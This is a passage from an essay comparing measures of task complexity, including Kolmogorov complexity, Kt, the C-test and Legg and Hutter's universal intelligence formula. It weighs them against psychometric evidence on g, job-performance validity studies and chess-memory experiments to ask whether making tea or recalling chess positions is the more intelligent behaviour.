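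Halford's measure treats algebra and choosing a restaurant the same way, but Halford and colleagues restrict it to higher cognition, which excludes vision. They regard vision as the work of specialised modules, which handle more information than reasoning can but place no measurable load on it. They draw this distinction because we can decide to change how we reason about a problem, but we can't reprogram our visual system by thought. The boundary is sensible for a theory of reasoning, but using the measure to compare chess with making tea would decide part of the question in advance. Recognising a cup on a crowded worktop would add nothing to the measured complexity of making tea, however much processing it took.

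### Program length and running time

Computer scientists have a measure with no such boundary, provided that what they want to measure can be written as a string of symbols. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string of a trillion zeros. A short program can print it by repeating one instruction, so K is small. A long random string almost never has a program much shorter than itself.

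Kolmogorov complexity (K) conflicts with the everyday idea of complexity. A hundred random digits have a K of around 330 bits, roughly the maximum for a string of that length, but memorising them is a task with a simple structure. K measures how much information the learner has to store, while Halford's measure counts how many things the learner has to relate at once. Both are reasonable meanings of "complex", but this task is complex by K and simple by Halford's measure.

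K is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can work it out for every string. Finding a short program that prints a string shows only that the string's K is no higher than that program's length. K also depends on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Legg and Hutter expect this amount to be small for any reasonable machine, but Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, stresses that the difference can be as large as we like. For example, we could toss a coin a million times and then design a programming language with one short command that prints the results. The string would take about a million bits in an ordinary language and almost none in the new one. Nobody would choose such a language, but only because we already have a view about which things should count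 as simple.

Another difficulty is that K ignores time. A program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, and because the rules are short, so is the program. K would then count perfect chess as fairly simple. Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, adds a charge for running time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length of p in bits + log<sub>2</sub>(running time of p)], over all programs p that output x.

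Because of the logarithm, doubling the running time adds one bit to Kt. If the chess program had to go through all 10<sup>120</sup> games in the estimate Kasparov quotes, its running time would add about 400 bits. Levin combined length with the logarithm of time because of a search method that runs all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more of the time. A program that is one bit longer gets half the share, so a program of length *l* that needs *t* steps finishes after roughly 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t* steps of the whole search. The logarithm of that product is *l* + log<sub>2</sub> *t*. Kt therefore estimates how long it would take to *find* an answer by trying programs, so it is closer to difficulty than K is.

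Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado used Kt in 1998 to build the C-test, which asks people to continue letter series like those in intelligence tests. Legg and Hutter's *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes the reasoning behind the test: if intelligence is the ability to deal with complexity, the most complex questions require the most intelligence, so a formal measure of complexity should yield a formal test of intelligence. Using Kt rather than K made the test practical, because Kt is computable.

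A very short program can generate the series *aaaaaaa*. The series *aacaeag*, another example in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), needs a longer one because it alternates *a, c, e, g* with a repeated *a*. Each series in the C-test must also have only one defensible answer. The test excludes *a, b, b, c, c* because writing the nth letter n times gives *c* next, writing *a* once and each later letter twice gives *d*, and the two rules are about equally short.

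Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, report that the original items ranged in complexity from 7 to 14, because easier ones looked trivial and harder ones were difficult even for the test's designers. People's scores correlated strongly with their results on some IQ tests, and people succeeded less often as the calculated complexity rose, though Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe the experiment as amateur. This is evidence that a measure defined without reference to people can predict what people find hard, at least for letter series.

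The same two researchers report that in 2003 a third-year undergraduate's project, a program of about 960 lines of Perl, scored above the human average on some of the standard IQ tests it took. It could also do slightly better than people on the C-test. The program looked for a few kinds of pattern, such as arithmetic progressions, which the student had chosen with such tests in mind. The test items were complex, but success on them indicated intelligence only in the kind of test-taker the designers had expected.

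*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) rebuilds the test with a language model as the reference machine. A "program" is now an instruction in ordinary English, and its length measures how improbable the wording is to the model, given the part of the series already shown. For example, the series *H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F* lists the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols. A bare computer would need the whole list, while a language model needs only a hint such as "chemical elements". The model continues *1, 3, 5, 7, 9* without any hint, so only the running time counts toward that pattern's complexity.

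Of the new test's 151 initial items, 51 passed every check when the reference machine was Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba. Hernández-Orallo gave these 51 to twelve language models, and the correlation between an item's Kt and the models' success on it was −0.79. Kt therefore predicted failure well, but its running-time term contributed very little, since the correlation without it was −0.78. Only 32 items passed with a still smaller reference model, which tended to give items higher complexity values.

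Choosing a language model makes the measure more meaningful to people, because it counts things as simple if someone with a general education would find them simple. It also makes the measure depend on a particular culture. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the items are in English and dominated by Western culture. The test also contains only sequences, so we can't infer from its success whether Kt would predict how hard people find carpentry.

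### Legg and Hutter's formula

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* mentions the criticism that the C-test is static, since a letter series doesn't respond to what the person does. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that covers action as well. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

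- π is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program. It receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that determines the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
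- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment's description, so 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight that the environment receives.
- Σ means that we add up the weighted results over every environment in E, and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

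The formula ignores task type, as a standard based on complexity requires. Proving theorems and catching a ball both count as environments, as long as somebody can specify them, and neither gets extra weight for being intellectual or physical.

However, the formula gives more complex environments less weight, halving it with each additional bit of complexity. Perfect performance in one 10-bit environment adds slightly more to the total than perfect performance in a thousand 20-bit environments. An agent therefore scores well by performing well in many environments, especially simple ones. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score very low, because it earned no reward outside chess and chess has a small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher.

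They give simple environments more weight because preferring the simplest explanation that fits is usually the intelligent choice. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a complicated polynomial fits the same numbers and gives 58. With this weighting, an agent that prefers simple explanations should score higher on average.

Legg and Hutter also warn against equating an environment's complexity with its difficulty. They imagine an intricate environment that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The agent would succeed without effort, even though predicting the environment would be nearly impossible. In their view, a problem is difficult if its *simplest good solution* is complex. The complexity of that solution would be a better measure for the complexity standard to use, since it leaves out complications that the performer can safely ignore, but their formula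 doesn't use it.

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, objects that when we test someone, we intuitively give difficult problems at least as much weight as easy ones. The C-test does this by multiplying the proportion of correct answers at each difficulty level *h* by *h<sup>e</sup>* and adding up the results. If *e* is 0, all levels count equally, and if *e* is above 0, harder levels count for more. He argues that the natural way to extend the test to interactive tasks is to grade them by the complexity of an acceptable solution. This is close to what a defender of the complexity standard has in mind, but someone still has to choose *e*, because the theory of program length doesn't determine it.

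### A bit count for chess and tea

Nobody has calculated K or Kt for making tea, but a rough count of bits is easy and shows why the result would be hard to interpret. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

Recording one choice among *n* equally likely options takes log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so a choice among 32 takes 5. Suppose a chess game lasts 80 moves, 40 by each player, with about 30 legal options at each turn. Each move then takes about 4.9 bits. One could record two minutes of tea-making as ten steps, such as "fill the kettle", each chosen from 30 kitchen actions. Or one could record it as the movement of seven joints in one arm, setting each joint to one of eight positions ten times a second, which takes three bits per setting.

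| Record | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Chess game, move by move | 80 × log<sub>2</sub> 30 | about 390 |
| Tea, as ten named steps | 10 × log<sub>2</sub> 30 | about 50 |
| Tea, as settings of seven joints | 7 × 10 × 120 × 3 | 25,200 |

The chess game contains about eight times as much information as making tea when both are described as lists of steps, but making tea contains more than sixty times as much as the chess game when both are described as joint settings. Changing the level of description reverses the ranking, even though the tasks stay the same.

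Raw bit counts are only upper bounds on complexity, so the third row doesn't show how complex tea-making really is. An arm moves smoothly, so its position at one moment largely predicts its position a tenth of a second later, and a short program could reproduce much of the record. The chess record would shrink too, because good players seldom choose evenly among 30 moves and many openings can be recorded by name. We don't know which record would shrink more. The comparison is also uneven, because it counts moves for chess but joint positions for tea-making. If a grandmaster spent two minutes writing the game down, recording his arm's joints ten times a second would produce the same 25,200 bits.

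The two tasks also differ in what counts as success. Reciting a game means reproducing one particular string, so most of its information matters. But many different arm movements can produce an acceptable cup of tea, as with the hammer strokes of Bernstein's blacksmiths. Most of the 25,200 bits therefore record details that could have been different.

A fairer comparison would use Legg and Hutter's idea of difficulty and look for the shortest set of instructions that reliably succeeds. For reciting one game, those instructions are roughly the compressed game. For making tea, they must cover how to recognise cups, grip them and stop pouring in time, in every kitchen where we expect the person to manage. That might take much more than 390 bits, but the length depends on what the reference machine can already do. If grasping a cup is a built-in command, as it more or less is for a healthy adult,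 the instructions are close to a recipe. If the machine starts with only motor voltages and camera pixels, they include most of a theory of vision and movement. Two people may therefore both be right when one calls making tea simple and the other calls it enormously complex, because they are assuming different starting points.

### Skill, learning and the lack of a single scale

François Chollet has a more basic objection to grading performances by complexity. In his view, performance on any task, however complex, measures skill, which a system can acquire through practice or through knowledge its designers built in. His full definition of intelligence, which Gurevich quotes, is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, relative to what it already knew, how much experience it has had, and how far the new task goes beyond that experience. The Perl program illustrates his point because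 it did well on complex items but couldn't have learned anything else. A grandmaster's recital or a cup of tea made by a practised hand wouldn't be much evidence of intelligence either, because both performers have had years to become good at what they do.

A defender of the complexity standard could accept this and apply the standard to learning. It would then measure how complex a task someone can master after a given amount of practice, whether the task is mathematical or manual. Chollet's own formalism similarly uses program length to measure how far a task goes beyond a learner's training. He takes the length of the shortest program that solves the task when starting from the best solution to the training tasks, and divides it by the length of the shortest program that solves the task from scratch. A result near 0 means training supplied almost everything, and a result near 1 means it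 supplied almost nothing.

Gurevich shows that the choice of reference machine affects this fraction more seriously than it affects K. If the two lengths are 1 and 100 bits, the fraction is 1/100. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, they become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the fraction is almost 1. The added constant matters little to K when a program is long, but here it can make a trivial extension of training count as completely new. Gurevich accepts that one could in principle fix a single language with little built-in information, but he doubts that the formalism adds much to Chollet's idea. He likes the idea itself, though he thinks efficient learning is only one manifestation of intelligence.

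Judging by learning does have a practical advantage. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone who defines intelligence by performance must test an ever-growing list of tasks, while those who define it by adaptation can measure how quickly a system learns something new. The paper cites Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's proposal to send a machine to a random kitchen and see whether it can make coffee.

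A drawback of this reply is that we can no longer judge a single act by itself. Two carpenters might build equally intricate staircases, one after a year of training and the other after ten. Their work is equally intelligent by the original complexity standard, but by Chollet's definition the carpenter who learned faster is more intelligent, provided both started with the same knowledge. Both judgements are useful, but people who argue over whether making tea is "intelligent behaviour" are usually talking about the act, while Chollet's definition is about the person or machine that performs it.

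Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, raise a problem that affects both versions. They also understand intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments, and they don't limit it to intellectual work. They say that vision, grasping with five fingers and responding to emotional cues all require intelligence. But they see no non-arbitrary way to sort the many possible goals and environments into types and weigh them against each other. If one model of general intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another about as plausible will give a very different result. They conclude that intelligence has a huge number of dimensions and that no single scale can rank everything that has it.

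Legg and Hutter derive their weights from a general principle about simplicity rather than a preference for particular tasks such as chess, but the weights still depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. Hernández-Orallo points out that a suitable choice can turn their formula into virtually any performance measure. His own solution, a language model trained on human writing, avoids the more absurd choices, but only by adopting a human point of view.

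A better reply is that the complexity standard doesn't need a single scale. Building a curved staircase involves more parts than playing noughts and crosses, more relations between them and more adjustment along the way, so it is more complex on any reasonable weighting of the three. Where the measures conflict, as they do for chess recall and making tea, a defender of the standard should admit that neither task is more complex overall.

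This weaker standard is still somewhat useful, but it can't support the claim that tea-making is *more* intelligent than reciting a chess game. It also gives no reason to expect that someone who handles one complex task well will handle another well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that a measurable general ability underlying performance in many domains would partly solve their problem, though they doubt that one exists. For people, unlike machines, psychologists have over a century of test scores in which to look for such an ability. Scores on different tests correlate positively, and the common factor g is derived from those correlations.

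## What intelligence test scores show about complexity and content

To find g, psychologists start with a table of correlations between tests. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and it is positive when people who do well on one test tend to do well on the other. Charles Spearman, the English psychologist who proposed g in 1904, supposed that every test score reflects something all the tests share, plus something specific to that test. If he was right, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their g-loadings.

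Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and figure puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and figure puzzles at 0.42. The only positive loadings that fit these correlations are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for figure puzzles. With a larger battery, no set of loadings fits perfectly, so analysts look for the closest fit and usually add narrower factors, such as verbal or spatial ability. They don't have to decide beforehand which tests need more intelligence. But the loadings depend on which tests are included, and the calculation uses only differences between people.

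In 1927 Spearman concluded that any test measures a person's g as well as any other, provided that it correlates equally strongly with g. He called this the "indifference of the indicator". The principle follows almost from the arithmetic, but it is surprising that tests with very different content can correlate strongly with g. Warne, in *In the Know*, describes two common kinds of test item. In one, the test-taker chooses the word that doesn't belong among "photograph, painting, calculator, sculpture". In the other, they choose the missing piece of a pattern of geometric shapes. The word item requires vocabulary and the pattern requires almost none, yet people who do well on one kind tend to do well on the other. This counts against ranking behaviour by type, at least within the range of types that the tests include.

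### Why complex tests draw more on g

If content doesn't give a test its high loading on the general factor, complexity is the obvious candidate. In *The complexity continuum in the radex and hierarchical models of intelligence*, Marshalek, Lohman and Snow (1983) compared factor analysis with the radex, a map that places strongly correlated tests close together. Verbal, numerical and figural tests usually fall into different slices of the map, as in a pie, and the more complex tests of each kind lie nearer the centre. Using tests taken by high-school students, Marshalek and colleagues showed that tests nearer the centre correlate more strongly with the general factor. Content and complexity therefore vary separately on the map, so a verbal test can be as near the centre, or as far from it, as a figural one.

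The weak point is that the complex tests were identified by "apparent processing complexity", a redefinition of complexity as how much mental work a test seems to involve. A researcher who already knows that pattern puzzles have high g-loadings may easily see complexity in them. A count of the variables a person must relate at once, like the one Halford and colleagues proposed, would be a more independent check.

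Digit span gives a cleaner comparison because the content stays the same and only the required operation changes. A tester reads out a list of digits, and the person repeats it in the same order (forward span) or in reverse (backward span). Backward span requires holding the list in mind while rearranging it. Arthur Jensen and Richard Figueroa reported in 1975 that backward span correlated more strongly with children's IQ than forward span did.

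The backward version is also more difficult, since most people manage fewer digits that way. Its difficulty, rather than its complexity, might therefore explain its stronger correlation with g. We could test this by comparing a long forward list with a shorter backward one that people fail equally often. If the backward list still correlated more strongly with g, difficulty alone couldn't be the reason. Some people may also reverse the digits by picturing them, in which case the backward version draws on a visual ability too.

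Two theories could explain why more complex tests have higher g-loadings. On Spearman's view, a complex task needs more of a single general capacity. His critic Godfrey Thomson thought there might be no such capacity, and proposed that the mind has a great many small, independent elements and each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose one test uses a random half of the elements and another uses a random tenth. The expected correlation between the two tests is the square root of the product of these fractions, about 0.22, and their g-loadings are the square roots of the fractions, about 0.71 and 0.32. The test that uses more elements has the higher g-loading, even without a general capacity. *A gaggle of g's* notes that both theories have gained supporters. Hans Eysenck found Thomson's unlikely because of reaction times on elementary tasks.

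Thomson's theory would support the complexity standard if every task sampled the same pool of elements. It supports the standard much less if movement relies mostly on elements that puzzles don't use, because a test of cabinetmaking might then involve an enormous number of elements and still have a g-loading near zero. I think this is the main difficulty with using g-loading to measure complexity. A task's g-loading measures how much it has in common with the other tasks in the battery, which is a good guide to complexity only when the tasks are fairly similar.

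### Mental tests and complex jobs

Work includes a much wider range of activities than a test booklet does. The psychologist John Hunter analysed 515 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, twelve tests that the US Employment Service used to match people to jobs. Each study compared workers' scores with some measure of how well they did, usually a supervisor's rating. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, went back to the technical reports on the battery and re-estimated his results:

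| Job complexity | Hunter's correlation with performance | Re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Low | 0.39 | 0.32 |

Both sets of figures rise with complexity. Spearman's principle seems to apply outside the classroom, since the jobs had little in common with vocabulary tests.

But these correlations are corrected, and the raw ones in Hunter's studies averaged only about 0.25. Analysts adjust them upwards because supervisors' ratings are unreliable, which hides part of any real relationship. They also adjust for range restriction. If an employer has already turned away low scorers, the remaining workers differ less from one another than the applicants did, which lowers the correlation. Together, Hunter's corrections raised the observed correlations with job performance by 61 percent.

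The National Academies' *GATB Validities* (1989) argued that Hunter's corrections were far too large. Hunter had treated the whole American workforce as the applicant pool for each job, although few people with advanced degrees apply for minimum-wage work. The report made no correction for range restriction and a smaller one for unreliable ratings, which raised the figures by 12 percent. Salgado and Moscoso defend Hunter on the applicant pool, citing evidence that real applicants' scores vary nearly as much as the population's. They also found more range restriction in highly complex jobs. Correcting for it therefore raises the figures for those jobs most, so how much the figures rise with complexity depends partly on the correction.

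The committee also had 264 newer studies, covering 38,521 workers, in which the raw correlations were lower. Its results separate the battery's mental tests from its tests of coordination and dexterity. The "older" figures below are Hunter's, and the "newer" ones use the committee's smaller correction:

| Kind of job | Mental tests, older | Mental tests, newer | Dexterity tests, older | Dexterity tests, newer |
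|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up machines, precision work | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Synthesising data | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Analysing, compiling, computing | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Copying, comparing | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Feeding and unloading machines | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Hunter's figures for the top two rows are the best evidence here that complexity matters and type doesn't. Setting up machines is complex work with things, synthesising data is complex work with information, and mental tests predicted performance in both about equally well. In the newer studies, mental tests predict performance worst for setting up machines and still predict it best for synthesising data, though only 630 workers did data-synthesising jobs. The newer machine set-up figure comes from 3,900 workers, more than three times as many as Hunter had. In these studies,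 prediction improves with complexity only in the data jobs, and only slightly.

Nobody has explained the fall. The National Academies committee looked at changes in the mix of jobs, the kind of performance measure, range restriction, the inclusion of more minority workers and the pooling of employers, but none of these accounted for it, and the committee called it a mystery. Salgado and Moscoso's re-estimates don't resolve this, because they relied on written reports, which the committee could not obtain for the newer studies. Their sample was only about 6,000 people larger than Hunter's, so it probably includes few of the 38,521 people in the newer studies.

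The average has since fallen further. In 2022 Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens argued that researchers had corrected for range restriction in many studies without a good basis. They lowered the usual estimate for general mental ability from 0.51 to 0.31. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth disputed their reasoning the following year, and researchers still disagree about when to correct. In 2024 Sackett and other colleagues analysed 113 studies from more recent decades and estimated 0.22. These estimates are averages across jobs. A lower average is compatible with a real difference between simple and complex jobs, but it makes a large one less likely.

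Salgado and Moscoso put the correlation between mental ability and success in training at 0.62 for highly complex jobs and 0.55 for simple ones, a much smaller gap than for job performance. One explanation is that learning even a simple job means dealing with something new, which would fit Chollet's view that intelligence shows in learning rather than in practised performance. Another is that trainers often measure success with written tests, and people who are good at written tests will do well on them whatever the job.

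### Who decided which jobs were complex?

Hunter took his complexity levels from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which US government analysts rated how each job required workers to deal with data, people and things. A job counted as highly complex if it had one of the top two ratings for data, or the top rating for things, which meant setting up machines. Most other jobs got their level from the data rating alone.

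The dictionary, for example, rated a carpenter's handling of things as "precision working", the second-highest level, but this had no effect on Hunter's classification. Hunter's scale placed carpenters at medium complexity because their work with data counted as compiling. Some manual work could reach the top of the scale, but most kinds of manual complexity did not count.

The ratings for manual work were also much less consistent. *An Assessment of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (Cain, 1980) reports that experienced analysts from seven field centres rated 24 job descriptions. The strictest estimate of consistency, where 1 is perfect, was 0.84 for data and 0.25 for things. Ratings for things depended heavily on which description of a job the analysts read. A rating this noisy will seem only weakly related to anything else, including test scores, even when the underlying relationship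 is strong.

The analysts found it difficult to agree on how complex the handling of objects was, even though they had seen a great deal of factory work. In the records Cain examined, 67 percent of the workplaces they visited were in manufacturing, compared with 8 percent of American workplaces.

Some researchers measure job complexity with a broader mixture of the dictionary's ratings. Cain looked for patterns among 44 ratings of 1,172 occupations. The largest, which Cain calls "substantive complexity", combined work with data and people, schooling, and the analysts' own judgements of how much intelligence, verbal ability and numerical ability a job needed. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work with things formed a separate pattern of motor skill. If we define complexity that way, we should expect intelligence tests to predict best in complex jobs, because analysts have already sorted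 the jobs partly by how much intelligence they seemed to need.

### Movement, practice and Gardner's body intelligence

The claim that content hardly matters would be more convincing if test batteries had varied their content more. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, trace a preference for written answers to the way schools adopted the early tests. Economics from the Top Down's *Why ‘General Intelligence’ Doesn’t Exist* (2020) objects more bluntly that test-takers sit at a desk responding to words, and that tests leave out athletic and artistic skill because people call them talent in everyday speech. Pavese's charge that testing is elitist is partly about this selection of content.

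The blog post also argues that differences in general intelligence would shrink towards zero if we kept adding tasks, because nobody is best at everything. Its first simulation assumes that a person's skills are uncorrelated, which the post acknowledges is unrealistic. If skills instead correlate at 0.3 on average, the variance of people's average scores stays at or above 30 percent of the variance on a single test, no matter how many tests are included. So g can persist across a very long list of tasks, provided that the new ones also correlate with the old. Nobody has tested a broad enough battery to know whether they would if the list included dancing, plastering and catching a ball.

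The available evidence suggests that correlations with g drop sharply for tests of movement and dexterity. They are usually weak, and the tests often correlate weakly with one another too. Edwin Fleishman, who began testing American airmen on specially built apparatus in the 1950s, concluded that there were several largely separate motor abilities rather than one general one. The aptitude battery that Hunter analysed is unusual in including dexterity tests. In his figures, dexterity predicts performance best in machine-feeding jobs, where mental ability predicts it worst. The National Academies committee also found that dexterity tests predicted better in samples of workers with less schooling, while the mental tests predicted better in samples with more.

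However, the separation isn't complete. The committee describes the battery's mental, perceptual and dexterity scores as highly correlated with one another. Age may explain part of this, because older groups of workers scored lower on all three, especially dexterity. Any sample that mixes young and old will therefore show some correlation between dexterity and mental scores.

A task's low correlation with g may also reflect how much practice people have had. In 1988 the psychologist Phillip Ackerman proposed that people learning a task first work out what to do, and that general ability matters most at this stage. If the rules stay the same, the task's correlation with general ability usually falls with practice. Perceptual speed becomes more important, and on his account motor ability eventually does too. If the task keeps changing in ways that keep people from forming a routine, general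 ability still matters.

Ackerman's account makes it hard to treat g-loading as a fixed property of a task. With the same screen, keys and rules, a task can have a high g-loading at first and a lower one after a month of practice. One could say either that chunking has made the task less complex for the learner, or that the task is as complex as before but the learner no longer needs to reason about it. The g-loading may also fall because practice often makes people's scores more alike, and smaller differences are harder to predict.

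The job studies don't obviously confirm the last part of Ackerman's theory, that motor ability matters more after long practice. If it does, dexterity tests should predict best among experienced workers. In the aptitude battery, they predicted slightly worse in samples with more experience, with a correlation of −0.16 across studies. This is weak evidence, because the experienced samples were also older and the jobs varied, whereas the theory is about the same people getting better at the same task.

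In *Frames of Mind* (1983), Howard Gardner drew a more radical conclusion from the variety of human skills, proposing several separate intelligences. One was bodily-kinesthetic intelligence, the capacity to control one's movements and handle objects skilfully. Dancers, surgeons and craftspeople have a lot of it. He based his list on signs such as whether brain damage can spare or destroy an ability on its own, whether it appears in prodigies, and whether it has a plausible evolutionary history, rather than on correlations between tests.

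Psychometricians replied that abilities Gardner treats as separate are correlated. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of eight intelligences on his list. Most of the tests that relied on thinking, including the linguistic, logical and spatial ones, had substantial g-loadings, while the bodily-kinesthetic tests had low ones. Gardner answered that the tests relied too much on language and logic to measure the intelligences he had in mind.

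Both Gardner and his critics can cite the low g-loading for movement. Gardner should expect it if bodily skill really is separate, while his critics can take it as a reason to call bodily skill a talent rather than an intelligence. This result can't settle the dispute, because they disagree about whether "intelligence" means whatever g measures. Gardner's theory also does little to support or undermine the complexity standard. He ranks movement higher than the tests do, but he still sorts abilities by type, and his list doesn't show whether a complicated dance takes more intelligence than a simple sum.

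### Tasks that nearly everyone does well

All of this evidence depends on differences between people. If every adult in a study makes an acceptable cup of tea, the scores don't vary, and we can't calculate a correlation with anything. If 1 percent failed, and they were exactly the 1 percent with the lowest g, the link between general ability and success would be as strong as possible, yet the correlation would be only about 0.27. It would be low mostly because nearly everyone can make tea, but we could easily mistake it for a sign that making tea hardly involves intelligence.

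Pothos and Widdows write that we wouldn't call an individual intelligent for learning to walk or ride a bicycle, because such skills are "default competencies" that most members of the species have. That is reasonable if the aim is to tell people apart. Test designers leave out tasks that everyone can do because they don't help an employer or a school compare people, so g describes the tasks on which people differ. But a task that doesn't help compare people, such as crossing a busy room, can still be complex.

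Finer scoring, such as timing people as they make tea or weighing the water they spill, would produce some differences. These might reflect care, haste, grip strength or familiarity with the kettle. A weak correlation with g would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the task is simple, that it is complex but relies on abilities the test battery leaves out, or that decades of practice have removed the need for reasoning.

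## Experiments on memory for chess positions

Healthy adults differ far more in how well they recall a chess position than in how well they make tea. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found the differences in recall in the 1940s while studying what strong players do that weaker ones don't. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead, but chose better moves to consider. The clear difference was in memory. De Groot showed players a position from a recent grandmaster game for five seconds or less and asked them to rebuild it. Masters and grandmasters usually put 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces on the right squares, and players below that level did much worse.

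A photographic memory would explain this, but it should then work for any arrangement of pieces. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, compared positions from real games with scrambled ones, which had the same pieces on random squares. They tested a master, a beginner and a Class A player, who was a strong club player two grades below master. Each looked at a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it with no time limit. These are the average results after one look at real positions:

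| Player | Middle game (24–26 pieces) | Endgame (12–15 pieces) | Second set, from a puzzle book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 pieces | about 8 pieces | 81% correct |
| Class A | about 8 pieces | about 7 pieces | 49% correct |
| Beginner | about 4 pieces | about 4 pieces | 33% correct |

On the scrambled boards, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage depended on the pieces being arranged as they tend to be in real games.

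Chase and Simon added the puzzle positions because their master had done worse than de Groot's. The master had complained that some of the first positions looked unreasonable or came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. He recognised the game behind four of the nine new positions within a second, but he got only slightly more of the pieces right on those four (83 percent) than on the rest (79 percent), so he wasn't simply remembering famous games.

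The experiment tested only three players, and each saw just four scrambled boards in the memory test. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) largely repeated it with 25 rated players and 25 people who couldn't say correctly how a knight or a pawn moves. The players and non-players differed in nearly every aspect of how they grouped the pieces of real positions, and among the rated players, the largest group of pieces tended to grow with skill.

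### What the master stores

Chase and Simon thought that masters recall pieces in chunks. On their theory, short-term memory holds only a few items, but an item can be a label for a familiar group of pieces stored in long-term memory. A master who sees a castled king behind its usual row of pawns can store one label and later use it to recall four or five pieces, while a beginner needs a separate item for nearly every piece.

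To find the chunks, the experimenters timed players as they placed the pieces. Pieces placed less than two seconds apart were usually connected in several ways, such as being adjacent, defending each other or sharing a colour. After longer pauses, the number of connections was much closer to chance. The master's chunks were rather ordinary. Of 77 groups in 14 positions, 60 involved a pawn chain, a castled king or a cluster of pieces of one colour.

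The results only partly fitted the theory. The master's first chunk in middle-game positions averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.4 for the beginner, as the theory predicted. But he also recalled more chunks, 7.7 on average against 5.3, although the theory predicted about the same number for everyone. Chase and Simon suggested that he might organise the chunks into some larger structure, or that he was filling gaps with good guesses. De Groot had pointed out that a player could get more than 44 percent of the pieces right just by setting up a typical position from master games. Guessing this way still requires knowledge of chess, and it doesn't help on a scrambled board.

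A larger problem for the theory came from showing players several boards in a row. If short-term memory holds seven chunks of four or five pieces, nobody should recall more than about 35 pieces. In *Templates in chess memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players up to five boards for five seconds each. The percentage of pieces recalled fell as the number of boards increased, but the experts still recalled more pieces than the theory's limit. One master gradually worked up to nine boards, averaging above 70 percent accuracy and placing as many as 160 pieces correctly.

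Gobet and Simon proposed that some chunks grow into *templates*. A template has a fixed core and slots that a player can quickly fill with whatever differs in the position at hand. Chassy, writing in the *Journal of Expertise*, gives the example of the isolated pawn, which has no pawn of its own colour on either neighbouring file. The structure can arise from several openings, and both players know roughly what to aim for in it, but the other pieces may be placed in various ways. On this account, the master stores much of the new information directly in long-term memory. That would also explain why other tasks disturb masters' memory for positions relatively little, as *Five Seconds or Sixty?* reports. Labels held only in short-term memory should be much easier to disrupt.

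Some psychologists think that masters also remember positions by what they mean. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes an argument by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang about the "bad bishop", a bishop on the same colour squares as several of its own side's pawns. Two boards can share this feature without looking alike, so a player who notices it isn't just matching a familiar picture. This would make recall a little more like understanding than the chunk theory suggests, though it would still be understanding of chess.

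### The small advantage on scrambled boards

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments on memory for scrambled chess positions and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's 1973 study, in which the master lost his whole advantage when the pieces were scrambled. Textbooks often report that result as true of experts in general.

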